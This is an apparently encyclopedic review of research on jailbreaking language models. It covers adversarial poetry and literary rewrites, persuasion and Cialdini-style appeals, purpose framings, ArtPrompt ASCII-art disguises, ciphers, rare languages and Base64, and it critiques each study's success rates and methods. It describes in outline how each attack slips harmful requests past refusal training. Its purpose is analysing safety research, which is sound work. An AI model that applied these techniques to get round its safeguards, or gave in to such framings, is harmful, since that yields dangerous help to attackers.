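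*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) is a follow-up essay on Portuguese and reports no experiment. Queiroz objects to the withheld poems and to the use of language models both to write the verse and to judge the answers. He also points out that the study doesn't separate meter, rhyme, line breaks and figures of speech, so the effect could come from unusual or complicated language in general. He proposes tests that vary the meter systematically in Portuguese, which has strong traditions of sung and improvised verse. Nobody yet knows whether the effect is larger or smaller in that language.

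### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Icaro Lab also investigated which poetic features matter. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model, again using DeepSeek-R1 to convert the AILuminate prompts. The success rate rose from 10% in prose to 47% in verse. They then added and removed poetic devices in 30 pairs of prompts, but no single device explained the effect. Removing rhyme from poems turned five unsafe answers into refusals, and adding rhyme to prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers. In those seven cases, however, the researchers had to replace alarming words with milder ones to fit the rhyme scheme, and they concluded that the new vocabulary made the difference. Putting the explicit terms back into the poems made the answers safer, and taking them out of the prose made the answers less safe.

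This makes verse more like the past-tense question, which can also omit the words that usually accompany a harmful request. Sorokoletova and colleagues think vocabulary explains only part of the effect and that an accumulation of stylistic oddities also contributes. But a defense that recognized poems would miss a prose request with the same substitutions.

The same paper also reports a much smaller difference between prose and verse. In a separate test of 20 pairs of prose and verse prompts on one model, with answers labeled by hand, six of the prose prompts and seven of the poems got unsafe answers. Such a small test can't rule out a real effect, but it would probably have shown a rise as large as the one on the converted benchmark. The 30% rate for prose is also a reason for caution about the original 62%. If prose versions of the original hand-written poems would have gotten unsafe answers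 as often as these did, verse accounts for less of that figure than it appears to.

The way the prompts were converted may explain some of the discrepancy. Sorokoletova and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to disguise the request and press for a harmful answer, as well as to change the form. The 2025 paper says that its instructions ruled out making the content more harmful, but the later instructions contain no such rule. Some of the rise from 10% to 47% may therefore come from prompts that asked for more than the originals did. Converting the same prompts into equally insistent prose would test this, but neither paper reports doing so.

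The lab returned to fiction in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), for which it wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories containing harmful material and asked 26 models for a literary analysis. The paper reports unsafe answers in 71% of cases, ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout. Its captions are inconsistent about whether the overall figure covers all 40 stories or only the ten most successful. If it covers only the ten, the rate for the full set would be lower. The study again includes no comparison with plain requests. A more basic problem is that the stories already contained the beginnings of a harmful procedure, so a model that merely repeated them could count as unsafe while telling the attacker nothing new.

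Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, they rewrote AILuminate tasks in several literary and scholarly styles and tried them on 31 models. The original wordings succeeded 3.8% of the time, and the rewritten ones between 37% and 65%, depending on the style. The gap between plain and literary wording therefore reappears on a larger set of models and in styles well beyond verse. However, they also belong to Icaro Lab, and no outside group appears to have repeated any of the lab's experiments. The lab has not published the material behind the stories and considers requests for access case by case.

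## Experiments with persuasion and stated purposes

In a persuasion jailbreak, the user usually states the request openly and adds a reason to grant it, such as an expert's approval, a deadline or a job that requires the information. A story or a poem, by contrast, can obscure the request. Many honest users also give reasons, so a model that ignored all reasons would serve them badly.

### Forty techniques and a model to apply them

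Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, drew on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 persuasion techniques. They report grouping these into 13 broad strategies, though their table shows 15. One strategy relies on credibility and includes endorsements from experts, authorities and ordinary people. Others rely on emotions, social norms, relationships or scarcity. The researchers class 31 of the techniques as ethical and nine, including threats, false promises and misrepresentation, as unethical.

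The definitions come with harmless examples about getting someone to quit smoking. The one for logical appeal lists the diseases that smoking causes and the damage that quitting would reverse. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to apply the techniques to harmful requests. The fine-tuned model took a plain request and the name of a technique and wrote a persuasive version. GPT-4 then scored the target model's answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success, which is a stricter standard than the poetry experiments used.

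The rewriting model sometimes changed the request as well as adding a reason. One published example makes an emotional appeal but asks only for a high-level description, which a model is probably more likely to provide than instructions. Some of the successes may therefore come from asking for less, although an answer still had to get the top harm score to count.

### The broad scan of GPT-3.5

Zeng and colleagues ran two studies that measured success differently. The first was a broad scan of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 wrote three harmful requests for each of 14 risk categories in OpenAI's usage policies, and the rewriting model produced 20 versions of each request with each technique. This made 33,600 prompts, 60 for each combination of technique and category. The success rate in this study is the share of prompts that drew a fully harmful answer.

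GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests but answered persuasive versions in every category. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats generally did poorly. The best technique also depended on the subject. Logical appeals worked better on requests for unauthorized legal advice than on political campaigning, where appeals to negative emotions worked well. Those emotional appeals were less effective on legal advice. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers cannot solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

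Fraud and illegal activity were the easiest categories, and hate, harassment and violence were among the harder ones. The past-tense experiments had a similar pattern. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasion on open models in Indian languages and also found that technical and procedural requests succeeded more often than requests for hate speech. Abusive vocabulary may again explain the difference.

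### Up to 400 prompts for one request

In the second study, Zeng and colleagues imitated a persistent user. They retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had worked in the broad scan, then attacked five models with 50 requests from AdvBench. If one technique failed, they tried the next in a new conversation. A trial covered all 40 techniques, and they allowed up to ten trials, so a single request could take up to 400 prompts. The success rate in this study is the share of requests that drew a fully harmful answer at least once.

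The table shows the results beside those of two other attacks. PAIR, in which one model repeatedly revises its prompt to another, used roughly as many prompts as three trials of persuasion.

| Target model | Persuasion, 3 trials | Persuasion, 10 trials | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 92% | 30% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% | 42% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | – | 4% | 0% |
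| Claude 2 | 0% | – | 4% | 4% |

The widely quoted figure of "over 92%" is a poor measure of how often a persuasive prompt works. If tries are independent, 400 prompts have roughly a 92% chance of at least one success even when each has only about a 0.6% chance of working. The comparison with PAIR is more informative because the budgets were similar, and persuasion did much better on the three models from Meta and OpenAI.

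The persuasion attack failed completely on both Claude models in three trials, and Zeng and colleagues call its performance on them very limited even with ten. Every other attack they tried also did badly on Claude, succeeding on at most two of 50 requests, so the models' resistance was not specific to persuasion. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may explain the resistance, but they did not test this, and Anthropic's training differed from its competitors' in other ways. A later Claude model did respond to persuasion in an experiment described below.

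### Whether abler models are easier to persuade

Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. They suggested that more capable models may be easier to persuade, at least in model families that respond to persuasion at all, because they understand arguments better and are more helpful. Their evidence is slight. After three trials, GPT-4 had complied with 88% of the 50 requests and GPT-3.5 with 86%, a difference of one request. After ten trials, GPT-3.5 had complied with one more request than GPT-4.

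A much larger comparison, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), found instead that more capable target models were harder to jailbreak. It paired attacking models with 29 targets in more than 600 combinations and measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The success rate fell steeply once the target outscored its attacker. The only exceptions were four early Llama models, which resisted better than expected from their scores.

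This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, however. For each pair, Panfilov and colleagues used the best result from four attacks. Only one of these was adapted from Zeng's, and it did worse overall than two of the others. They also allowed at most 25 attempts per request. Zeng's rewriting model, a version of GPT-3.5, was weaker than GPT-4 but succeeded on nearly every request with up to 400 attempts, so more attempts can evidently make up for some lack of ability.

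"Easier to persuade" can also mean either that a model gives in more readily to repeated contradiction or that arguments sway it more. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) make it possible to separate the two in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. They asked nine models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and safety. When a model answered correctly, they told it three times that another answer was right, either with no argument or with one of six techniques from Zeng's list. With no argument, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abandoned 32% of their correct answers on average. Logic or evidence raised this to about 40%. Seven smaller open models abandoned 76% without any argument. None of the techniques raised that rate, and emotional appeals lowered it by about ten points.

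The more capable models responded more to an argument's content but changed their answers much less often. On the safety questions, GPT-4o abandoned 12% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1 8B abandoned 94%. Tan and colleagues measured changes of answer, not whether the models gave harmful help. Still, their results suggest that Zeng was right about comprehension but probably wrong about its overall effect.

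Other evidence supports the point about comprehension. The models in *IndicSafeEval* were fluent in English and Hindi, and were easier to persuade in those languages than in some other Indian languages, where low success rates often reflected poor understanding rather than better safety. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) used models to mark answers and found that persuasive language affected GPT-4o's marks more than GPT-4o mini's, though refusal training presumably gives little protection in marking. *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) tested a different psychological attack on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that vulnerability stayed level or rose slightly with size. Bigger models are therefore not automatically safer, but the broad trend across models still goes against Zeng's suggestion.

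### Classic principles of influence

Several later studies replaced the 40 techniques with seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) had an uncensored model rewrite 520 AdvBench requests once for each principle, then tried the rewrites on six open models. Compared with the plain requests, the share of requests with at least one success rose from 19% to 72% on Vicuna, from 2% to 28% on Llama-2 and from 1% to 29% on Phi-4. Some of the increase comes from extra tries, because each request had seven persuasive versions and only one plain version.

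Many of the answers were also of little use. On Llama-3, 46% of requests counted as successes, but the answers scored an average of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much harmful information they contained.

The ranking of the principles varied by model. Scarcity did best on Vicuna and both Llama models, authority on Gemma and Phi-4, and unity on DeepSeek-R1. Authority did worst on Llama-3. Every model received the same rewritten prompts, so the differences must come from the models. *PsychJail* (2026) likewise found a different pattern of susceptibility in each of four open models. Neither result shows that one principle is stronger in general, since another way of expressing the same principle might rank differently.

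Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), including Cialdini, used a more careful design in *Call Me A Jerk*, pairing each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. To test authority, for instance, the user told GPT-4o mini that Andrew Ng, a famous AI researcher, had promised it would help. In the control, the promise came from a man who knew nothing about AI. The user then asked the model to call them a jerk or explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anesthetic. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%.

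In 2026 the group published a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, which tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, three newer models that reason before answering. The requests concerned six regulated substances, and partial answers also counted as compliance. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35% to 51%. The table gives the rates for each principle, with the control first and the persuasive version second.

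| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert asks or approves) | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (a smaller request comes first) | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (the user praises the model) | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity (the user does a favor first) | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
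| Scarcity (time is running out) | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (the user is like family) | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

The control rates in the 2025 study vary as much as the effects. GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in about 1% of conversations with one control prompt and nearly 100% with another, although neither prompt was meant to persuade. Incidental wording can evidently matter more than the principle being tested. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from 39 points to 28. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, while the order of the others changed between requests.

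Commitment may also work because the conversation already contains an example of the model complying, which has little to do with consistency. In the insult version, as Meincke and colleagues describe it, the model had already called the user a bozo on request when the next insult came up. The control conversation contained no such example. The nested-story experiments similarly suggested that a model is more likely to produce harmful text once it has begun to comply.

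For the 2026 requests, the researchers tried out many substances and kept those that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but the 16-point rise leaves open whether persuasion could change a firm refusal. For the substances they kept, the rise was consistent. It appeared in all 21 combinations of model and principle and was statistically significant in 19.

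The reasoning models sometimes detected the persuasion tactics. One model's reasoning included the line "The user is trying to butter me up." Two of the researchers told Dolan (2026), for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects a tactic, so they had to make their prompts subtler. The 2026 rates therefore come from prompts already adapted to newer models, and more obvious attempts would probably succeed less often.

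### The same request with different purposes

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) separated the purpose of a request from its content by testing every combination of the two. Kanke asked four models to respond to claims with misleading arguments that attacked the speaker, pointed to someone else's wrongdoing or changed the subject. The 80 claims ranged from "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" to contested political opinions and plain falsehoods. Kanke put each claim into seven framings and collected 23,990 replies.

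DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused at most about 1% of requests in every framing. The table gives the share of requests the other two models refused.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named fallacy, no purpose given | 38% | 33% |
| Named fallacy, for a political campaign | 85% | 100% |
| Named fallacy, to manipulate an opponent | 66% | 100% |
| Named fallacy, as a debate coach's example for students | 1% | 0% |
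| Choice of three fallacies, no purpose given | 1% | 1% |
| No fallacy named, no purpose given | 68% | 2% |
| No fallacy named, for a political campaign | 72% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 went from almost always refusing to never refusing when the framing changed from manipulation to coaching, with the same 80 claims. Changing the claim had much less effect. Average refusal rates for individual claims ranged only from 19% to 30%. Those averages include the two models that almost never refused, so the spread for Claude and GPT-5.5 together must have been about twice as large, or 22 points, which is still small compared with the effect of the framing.

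The claims differed in truth and controversy but hardly at all in how dangerous they were, so the results do not show that the models ignore harm. A misleading argument about the capital of Japan, for example, is not obviously more or less harmful than one about the World Cup. An equivalent test for jailbreaks would need to vary how dangerous the requested information was.

The framings also changed parts of the request other than its stated purpose. The coaching version gave the model a role and asked for an example, and between 89% and 99% of the replies named the fallacy as they demonstrated it. A labeled example is more useful to a student than to a manipulator, although anyone could delete the label. Kanke therefore attributes the effect to the structure of the whole request. The fifth row of the table supports this, since offering a choice of fallacies reduced refusals as much as coaching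 did without giving the models any reason to comply. Claude usually refused when told to attack a named opponent, but when given a free choice it picked that fallacy more often than the others, generally adding disclaimers. Two other models scored all the replies, and Kanke has not yet checked their scoring against human judgments.

### Persuasion or evidence about the user

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues cite a definition of persuasion as changing a person's beliefs, values or attitudes while leaving them free to decide. The jailbreak experiments, however, measure only whether a model complied. Meincke and colleagues say that models behave "as if" they were human, and call this parahuman behavior. They tentatively suggest that models learned from human text that people defer to experts and return favors, and that human raters then rewarded polite, cooperative answers.

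A different explanation is that the model treats the added words as evidence about who is asking and why. Suppose someone who asks how to open a lock claims to be a locksmith. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person means harm become

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | harmful user) / P(claim | harmless user).

If one asker in 100 is a burglar, the odds that a given asker is a burglar start at 1 to 99. If 30% of honest askers say they are locksmiths and only 10% of burglars pretend to be, the claim lowers the odds to about 1 to 300, and a model should become more willing to help. But any burglar can make the claim. Once they all do, it raises the odds to about 1 to 30, and the model should become more suspicious. On this account, a jailbreak succeeds because the model makes a reasonable inference from an outdated idea of who makes such claims.

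Some of the results fit this explanation well. GPT-5.5 and Claude refused more often when the user admitted wanting to manipulate someone, as expected if they treat a stated purpose as evidence. The drop in compliance when a model detects a tactic fits too, because flattery that looks calculated suggests the user has something to hide. But people react similarly to obvious sales tactics, so this drop does not rule out the parahuman explanation.

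Other results are harder to interpret. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request for steroid instructions 6% of the time when an unfamiliar woman asked and 66% when "your sister" did. The encounter is imaginary, so the family relationship isn't evidence that the user is trustworthy, though it might be weak evidence that the sister means well. The model may have responded to the character's apparent intentions rather than the user's, in which case this jailbreak has as much in common with fiction as with persuasion.

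The evidence explanation is weakest for cues that carry no information about intent. Telling GPT-4o mini that it had only 60 seconds to help raised its compliance with the insult request from 13% to 85%, although a deadline doesn't make an insult any more acceptable. Small open models gave up correct answers when the user merely repeated a wrong one. In the 2026 study, praise, favors and time pressure each added between 7 and 9 points, while social proof and unity, which do carry information about the user or about how normal the request is, added about 20. One would expect that difference if models responded partly to evidence and partly to learned social habits. But authority added only 10 points, and Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because so much depends on the wording.

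## Experiments with ASCII art and other encodings

Unlike persuasion, which leaves the request readable, an encoding hides some or all of it. The attacker hopes that the model will decode the request but that its refusal training will not cause it to refuse.

ASCII is a standard set of characters, 95 of them printable, which people have long arranged in rows to make pictures or large lettering. For example, a column of vertical bars with a row of underscores at its foot makes a capital L. A person sees the shape at a glance, but a language model receives the characters as one sequence, row after row, and has to work out which ones line up vertically.

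For ArtPrompt, Jiang and colleagues drew only the word most likely to trigger a refusal in each harmful request in ASCII art, and left the rest as ordinary text. The attack relies on the model reading the drawing too poorly to refuse, but still working out the word, partly from the rest of the sentence, so that it can give a useful answer. It isn't obvious how the same model could do both.

### Reading drawn letters

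Jiang and colleagues first tested how well five families of models could read ASCII art. One set of drawings had 8,424 single letters and digits in 234 fonts. Another had 8,000 sequences of two to four characters, most of them two characters long.

GPT-4 did best, but it read only 25% of the single characters and 3% of the sequences. GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 2 read between 11% and 14% of the single characters, and the smallest Llama-2 model read 1%. The prompt specified whether each character was a letter or a digit, so random guessing would have been right about 4% of the time on letters and 10% on digits. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions helped only slightly.

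The paper also scores partly correct answers, and by this measure GPT-3.5 got up to 54% of the characters right, but the figure is misleading. GPT-3.5 read almost no sequence completely, and it would have scored 53.8% if it had missed only one character in every sequence. The score must therefore have used a looser standard than the right character in the right place, such as giving credit for answers that were too long or in the wrong order.

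### The attack on five models

The researchers then tried the attack on the same 50 AdvBench requests they used to retest DeepInception. The table shows the share of answers that got the top harm score, except in the last column.

| Target model | Plain request | One lettering style | Several styles | Not refused, several styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 72% | 78% | 92% |
| Gemini Pro | 6% | 60% | 76% | 100% |
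| Claude 2 | 0% | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 16% | 32% | 98% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 14% | 20% | 68% |
| Average | 1% | 36% | 52% | 84% |

The paper's main result is an average success rate of 52%, which pools several lettering styles and so gives the attack more than one chance at each request. With one style the average was 36%, and even this is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the style with the highest success rate. PAIR, the best rival attack, averaged 28%, but it beat the one-style version on GPT-4 and both versions on Llama-2.

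Jiang and colleagues call ArtPrompt efficient because it needs only one round, but the attacker can send many prompts at once in that round, up to 150 per request according to *ArtPerception* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Yang, Cheng and colleagues also retested ArtPrompt with 160 requests on four small open models, to compare it with their own ASCII art attack. ArtPrompt raised the share of fully harmful answers from 2% to 11% on Llama-3, from 1% to 12% on Gemma-2 and from 4% to 27% on Qwen2. It did not help on Mistral 7B, which gave fully harmful answers to 45% of the plain requests and 43% of the disguised ones.

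### Acting on a word the model cannot read

GPT-4 read 3% of the short sequences but gave fully harmful answers to 32% of the requests. Part of the explanation is that the reading test was harder than the attack. The test used all kinds of lettering, while the attack used a handful of styles that every model read comparatively well. The sequences in the test also had no surrounding sentence to help the model guess. By Bayes' rule,

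P(word | drawing, sentence) ∝ P(drawing | word) × P(word | sentence).

In the reading test, the surrounding text gave no clues, so the model had to rely on the drawing. In the attack, the rest of the sentence can rule out nearly every other word. If someone asks how to open a [blank] without its key, the missing word is probably "lock", "door", "safe" or "car", and recognizing one letter could be enough to tell which.

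In the paper's worked example, GPT-4 correctly spelled out "counterfeit" from a drawing. A model that read each letter correctly a quarter of the time, independently, would get all eleven right about once in four million tries. The next word in the request was "money", so GPT-4 may have guessed the word partly from context.

Some drawings also reveal their letters, for example when the L is made of small Ls. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024) reports that models given drawn words as text failed on every one that did not contain the word's own letters. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of their drawings had this flaw. They also report no test with the word left blank, which would have shown how much the drawing contributed beyond the sentence around it.

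Their other experiments do suggest that the drawing helped the attack succeed. When they switched to lettering that all the models read badly, the average success rate fell from 36% to 24% with one style and from 52% to 38% with several. A less legible layout reduced it further, to 20% and 31%. If the attack worked only by confusing the model, harder drawings should have done at least as well. Claude 2 gave slightly more harmful answers with the harder lettering, but the average fits the idea that the model needs to understand part of the drawing.

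GPT-3.5 also seemed to refuse far more often with the less legible layout, as its non-refusal rate fell from 90% to 42%. The study identified refusals by keyword, so some may have been apologies for failing to read the word.

Drawing two words as ASCII art instead of one lowered the success rate on GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama-2, but raised it from 16% to 24% on GPT-4 and from 20% to 36% on Claude 2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had enough reasoning ability to cope with the second missing word. For a weaker model, hiding more of the sentence removes the context needed to infer the missing words.

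Yang and colleagues tested the link between reading and attack success more directly on Llama-3 8B. For each of eight ways of presenting the drawings, they measured how well the model read harmless letters and then how well the attack worked. Answers tended to be more harmful when the model read the letters better, with a correlation of 0.80 for the average harm score and 0.72 for the share of top scores. Reading performance had no clear relationship with how often the model refused. This suggests that legibility affects whether the answer is useful more than whether the model answers.

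Eight settings on one model are a small sample, however, and the paper's refusal figures are unreliable. For Mistral 7B, for example, it lists 45% of the answers to plain requests as fully harmful but only 34% as not refused. Under the paper's definitions, the first figure can't be higher than the second.

### Does poor reading cause the failure?

Jiang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to safety training that considers only the meaning of text, not its shape. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 60% of the single drawn characters and tested it on the rest. Its reading accuracy rose from 10% to 72%, but the share of answers to the attack that received the top harm score fell only from 72% to 64%.

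The researchers take the fall as a sign that this kind of training could help. But it amounts to four of the 50 requests, which could easily be chance, while reading accuracy had risen sevenfold. A simple breakdown shows why the result counts against poor reading as the main cause. Ignoring lucky answers from a model that never worked out the word,

attack success = P(works out the word) × P(fully harmful answer | works out the word).

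The first factor cannot be more than 1, so a 64% success rate means that the second was at least 64%. So even when the retrained model correctly identified the word, it still usually gave a fully harmful answer. The original GPT-3.5 gave no such answers when the same requests came in plain text.

Fine-tuning taught the model which letters the drawings showed, but the data contained no examples of refusing a request with a drawing in it. Jiang and colleagues may therefore be right that safety training needs such examples. The experiment shows only that learning to read the drawings was not enough. Even this conclusion needs some caution, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and the paper doesn't report how the retrained model handled the plain requests.

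In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) surrounded a fully readable request with decorative characters and presented it as artwork for comment, so the model did not have to read any drawings. Across eleven open-weight models and eight subjects, a standard classifier judged 62% of the answers harmful, against 42% for direct questions on the same subjects. The decorated prompts had the higher rate on nine of the eleven models. Since the request was not hidden, some of the effect of ASCII art attacks may come from the prompt's appearance or stated purpose.

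However, part of the 20-point gap may come from asking for more, because the artwork prompts described a scene and listed the missing details the user wanted, while the direct questions did neither. The models were also fairly permissive to begin with, as the 42% shows. Gu and colleagues used five judges, who agreed that the artwork version did better but disagreed about how much better. At least one judge disagreed with the majority on 63% of the artwork answers.

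### Ciphers and rare languages

Two studies from 2023 had already shown that an encoding works only on a model able to use it. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* tested whether models would hold harmful conversations in cipher. GPT-4 could use the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, Claude 2, Falcon and Llama-2 could not, and of these only Claude 2 managed a conversation in numeric character codes. A model that cannot follow a cipher is safe from that attack only because it lacks the ability. Even a capable model may answer less accurately in cipher.

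Translation hides a request less than other encodings do, since the text remains ordinary language. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that harmful requests in Zulu or Scots Gaelic, which have relatively little text available for training, got harmful answers from GPT-4 nearly half the time. The same requests in English succeeded less than 1% of the time. Combining several such languages raised the rate to about 79%, though it also gave the attacker more tries. The rate stayed below 15% in more widely used languages, so GPT-4's refusals carried over to other languages, but mainly to those with more training text.

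A disguise worked best when the model understood it but did not reliably refuse the request. Hmong and Guarani worked less well than Zulu because more of the answers were unclear. GPT-4 apparently knew those languages so poorly that it often failed to give a relevant reply.

### How well newer models read ASCII art

Newer models still struggle to read long strings drawn as ASCII art. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested whether such art could distinguish people from bots by giving six models 500 random strings of 7 to 15 characters, drawn in ASCII art and supplied as text. None of the models read a single string completely. On a measure of partial similarity, Gemini 3 Flash scored 39%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19% and GPT-5.2 13%.

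This is a much harder test than guessing one word in a sentence. A model that read 60% of the characters correctly would get fewer than 1% of these strings completely right, so models that scored zero may still have recognized some characters. Chong also did not measure how well people do on the test.

The likely cause is how models divide text into tokens. A tokenizer often merges neighboring characters, and which ones it merges depends on the characters around them. A vertical line that runs through five rows may therefore be split across five different tokens, with nothing to show that the pieces line up. More training on reading ASCII art may not fully make up for this.

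Scores are higher when models only have to choose what a picture shows from four options. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024), later updated with newer models, used 3,526 drawings by human artists. People identified about 98% of them, and random guessing would score 25%. Given the drawings as text, GPT-4o scored 43%, GPT-5 56%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51%. Open models barely improved between 2024 and 2025.

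In *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar four-option test, on which GPT-4o scored 75%, GPT-5-mini 62% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. GPT-4o's scores on the two tests differ greatly, probably because Jia and colleagues made theirs harder by choosing wrong options that were close to the right one and removing any words from the drawings. Neither test measures how well models read drawn words, so the results indicate only that the best models have improved at recognizing shapes in text.

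Models do much better when they receive the drawing as an image, which raises GPT-5's score on ASCIIEval from 56% to 88%. But this advantage can vanish when the characters have a meaning of their own. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, showed vision models pictures of negative words and asked whether the mood was negative, neutral or positive. GPT-4o was right every time when solid blocks formed the letters, but never when small cheerful words did, because it responded to the small words and missed the large one.

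In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) found the same weakness in eight newer vision models. On average, the models detected 45% of harmful words drawn in solid blocks but only 6% of those made from pleasant English words. Shrinking the image often helped, presumably because it blurred the small words and left the large shape visible. Both studies count a negative mood as a sign that the model read the word. This indirect measure may miss cases where the model read the word but did not find it negative.

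### What better reading should do to the attack

A model that reads encoded text better is more likely to work out the hidden word. Suppose a model works out the word 40% of the time and then gives a harmful answer half the time, so the attack succeeds 20% of the time. If the model learns to work out 90% of the words and nothing else changes, the success rate rises to 45%. If it also learns to refuse 95% of the requests it decodes, the rate falls to 4.5%. Improving a model's reading could therefore make the attack more successful until the model is also trained to refuse the requests it decodes.

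The results on Llama-3 8B fit the first part of this prediction, since more legible drawings produced more harmful answers. Yang and colleagues also tried the presentation that worked best on Llama-3 on three larger models, with one prompt per request. The share of fully harmful answers was 61% on DeepSeek-V3, 41% on GPT-4o and 25% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They give no rates for plain requests to these models, so the figures do not show how much the drawings raised the share of harmful answers.

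Models that reason before answering may be better at refusing these requests. If a model spells out the hidden word in its reasoning, the word appears in plain text, where refusal training is more likely to work. But recognizing the harm may not be enough, since OpenAI's o1 models sometimes noted that a past-tense request might be harmful and then answered it anyway.

A filter that checks only the prompt also has to be able to read the drawing. If a provider improves its main model but still screens prompts with a weaker one, more disguised requests could get past the filter to a model that can read them. Filters that also check the answer are less vulnerable, because ArtPrompt disguises a word in the question and the harmful answer normally comes back in ordinary text.

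## Explanations of the failure and evidence from inside the models

After GPT-3.5 learned to read letters drawn in ASCII art, it still gave fully harmful answers to most of the disguised requests. A model can therefore read a reworded request correctly and still not refuse it. Explanations of this failure differ mainly over whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it and answers anyway.

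Four explanations cover most of what researchers have proposed. Refusal may depend on surface words, so that a request without alarming vocabulary or a blunt demand doesn't trigger it. Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization, in which refusal training covers less than the model's abilities do, and competing objectives, in which helpfulness outweighs refusal. Finally, the rewording may change the meaning of the request, so that answering it is reasonable.

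| Explanation | Sign of harm inside the model | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Surface words | Weak once the alarming words are gone | The model also refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words |
| Mismatched generalization | Weak or strong, but no refusal follows | Training on refusals of the new form fixes that form |
| Competing objectives | Strong, but outweighed | More pressure to comply brings fewer refusals of the same request |
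| Real change of meaning | Weak, for good reason | Answers are less useful for the original request |

These explanations overlap, and more than one can be true of the same prompt. If a model learned to refuse blunt words because its refusal examples contained only blunt requests, its failure to refuse reworded requests is also a case of mismatched generalization.

### The case for competing objectives and mismatched generalization

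Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the formula that developers optimize. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's reinforcement learning maximized roughly

reward − β × D + γ × L,

where the reward reflects human preferences, D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The last two terms hold the model close to its old habits while the first pushes it toward safer answers. A prompt can exploit this by making a refusal look like a strange continuation or a failure to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve the problem, because the trade-off is built into the objective.

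They tested the idea with pairs of prompts, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. One prompt told GPT-4 to begin its answer in a way that a refusal would rarely follow. It worked on seven requests, while a control that asked for a plain greeting worked on two. Another prompt set rules that discouraged the usual language of refusal. It worked on eight requests, while a control that reversed the rules worked on none. The two prompts in each pair were about equally unusual, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the differences. The first gap is five requests and could be partly due to chance. The second gap is stronger evidence, and Claude v1.3 showed a similar one, with five successes against none.

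The main test of mismatched generalization used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about a third of the encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only one harmful answer, and 29 of its 32 replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't follow the encoding. The weakness appeared only in the model that could read the request, as with ciphers and rare languages. However, Base64 also removes every alarming word, so the result also fits the surface-word account.

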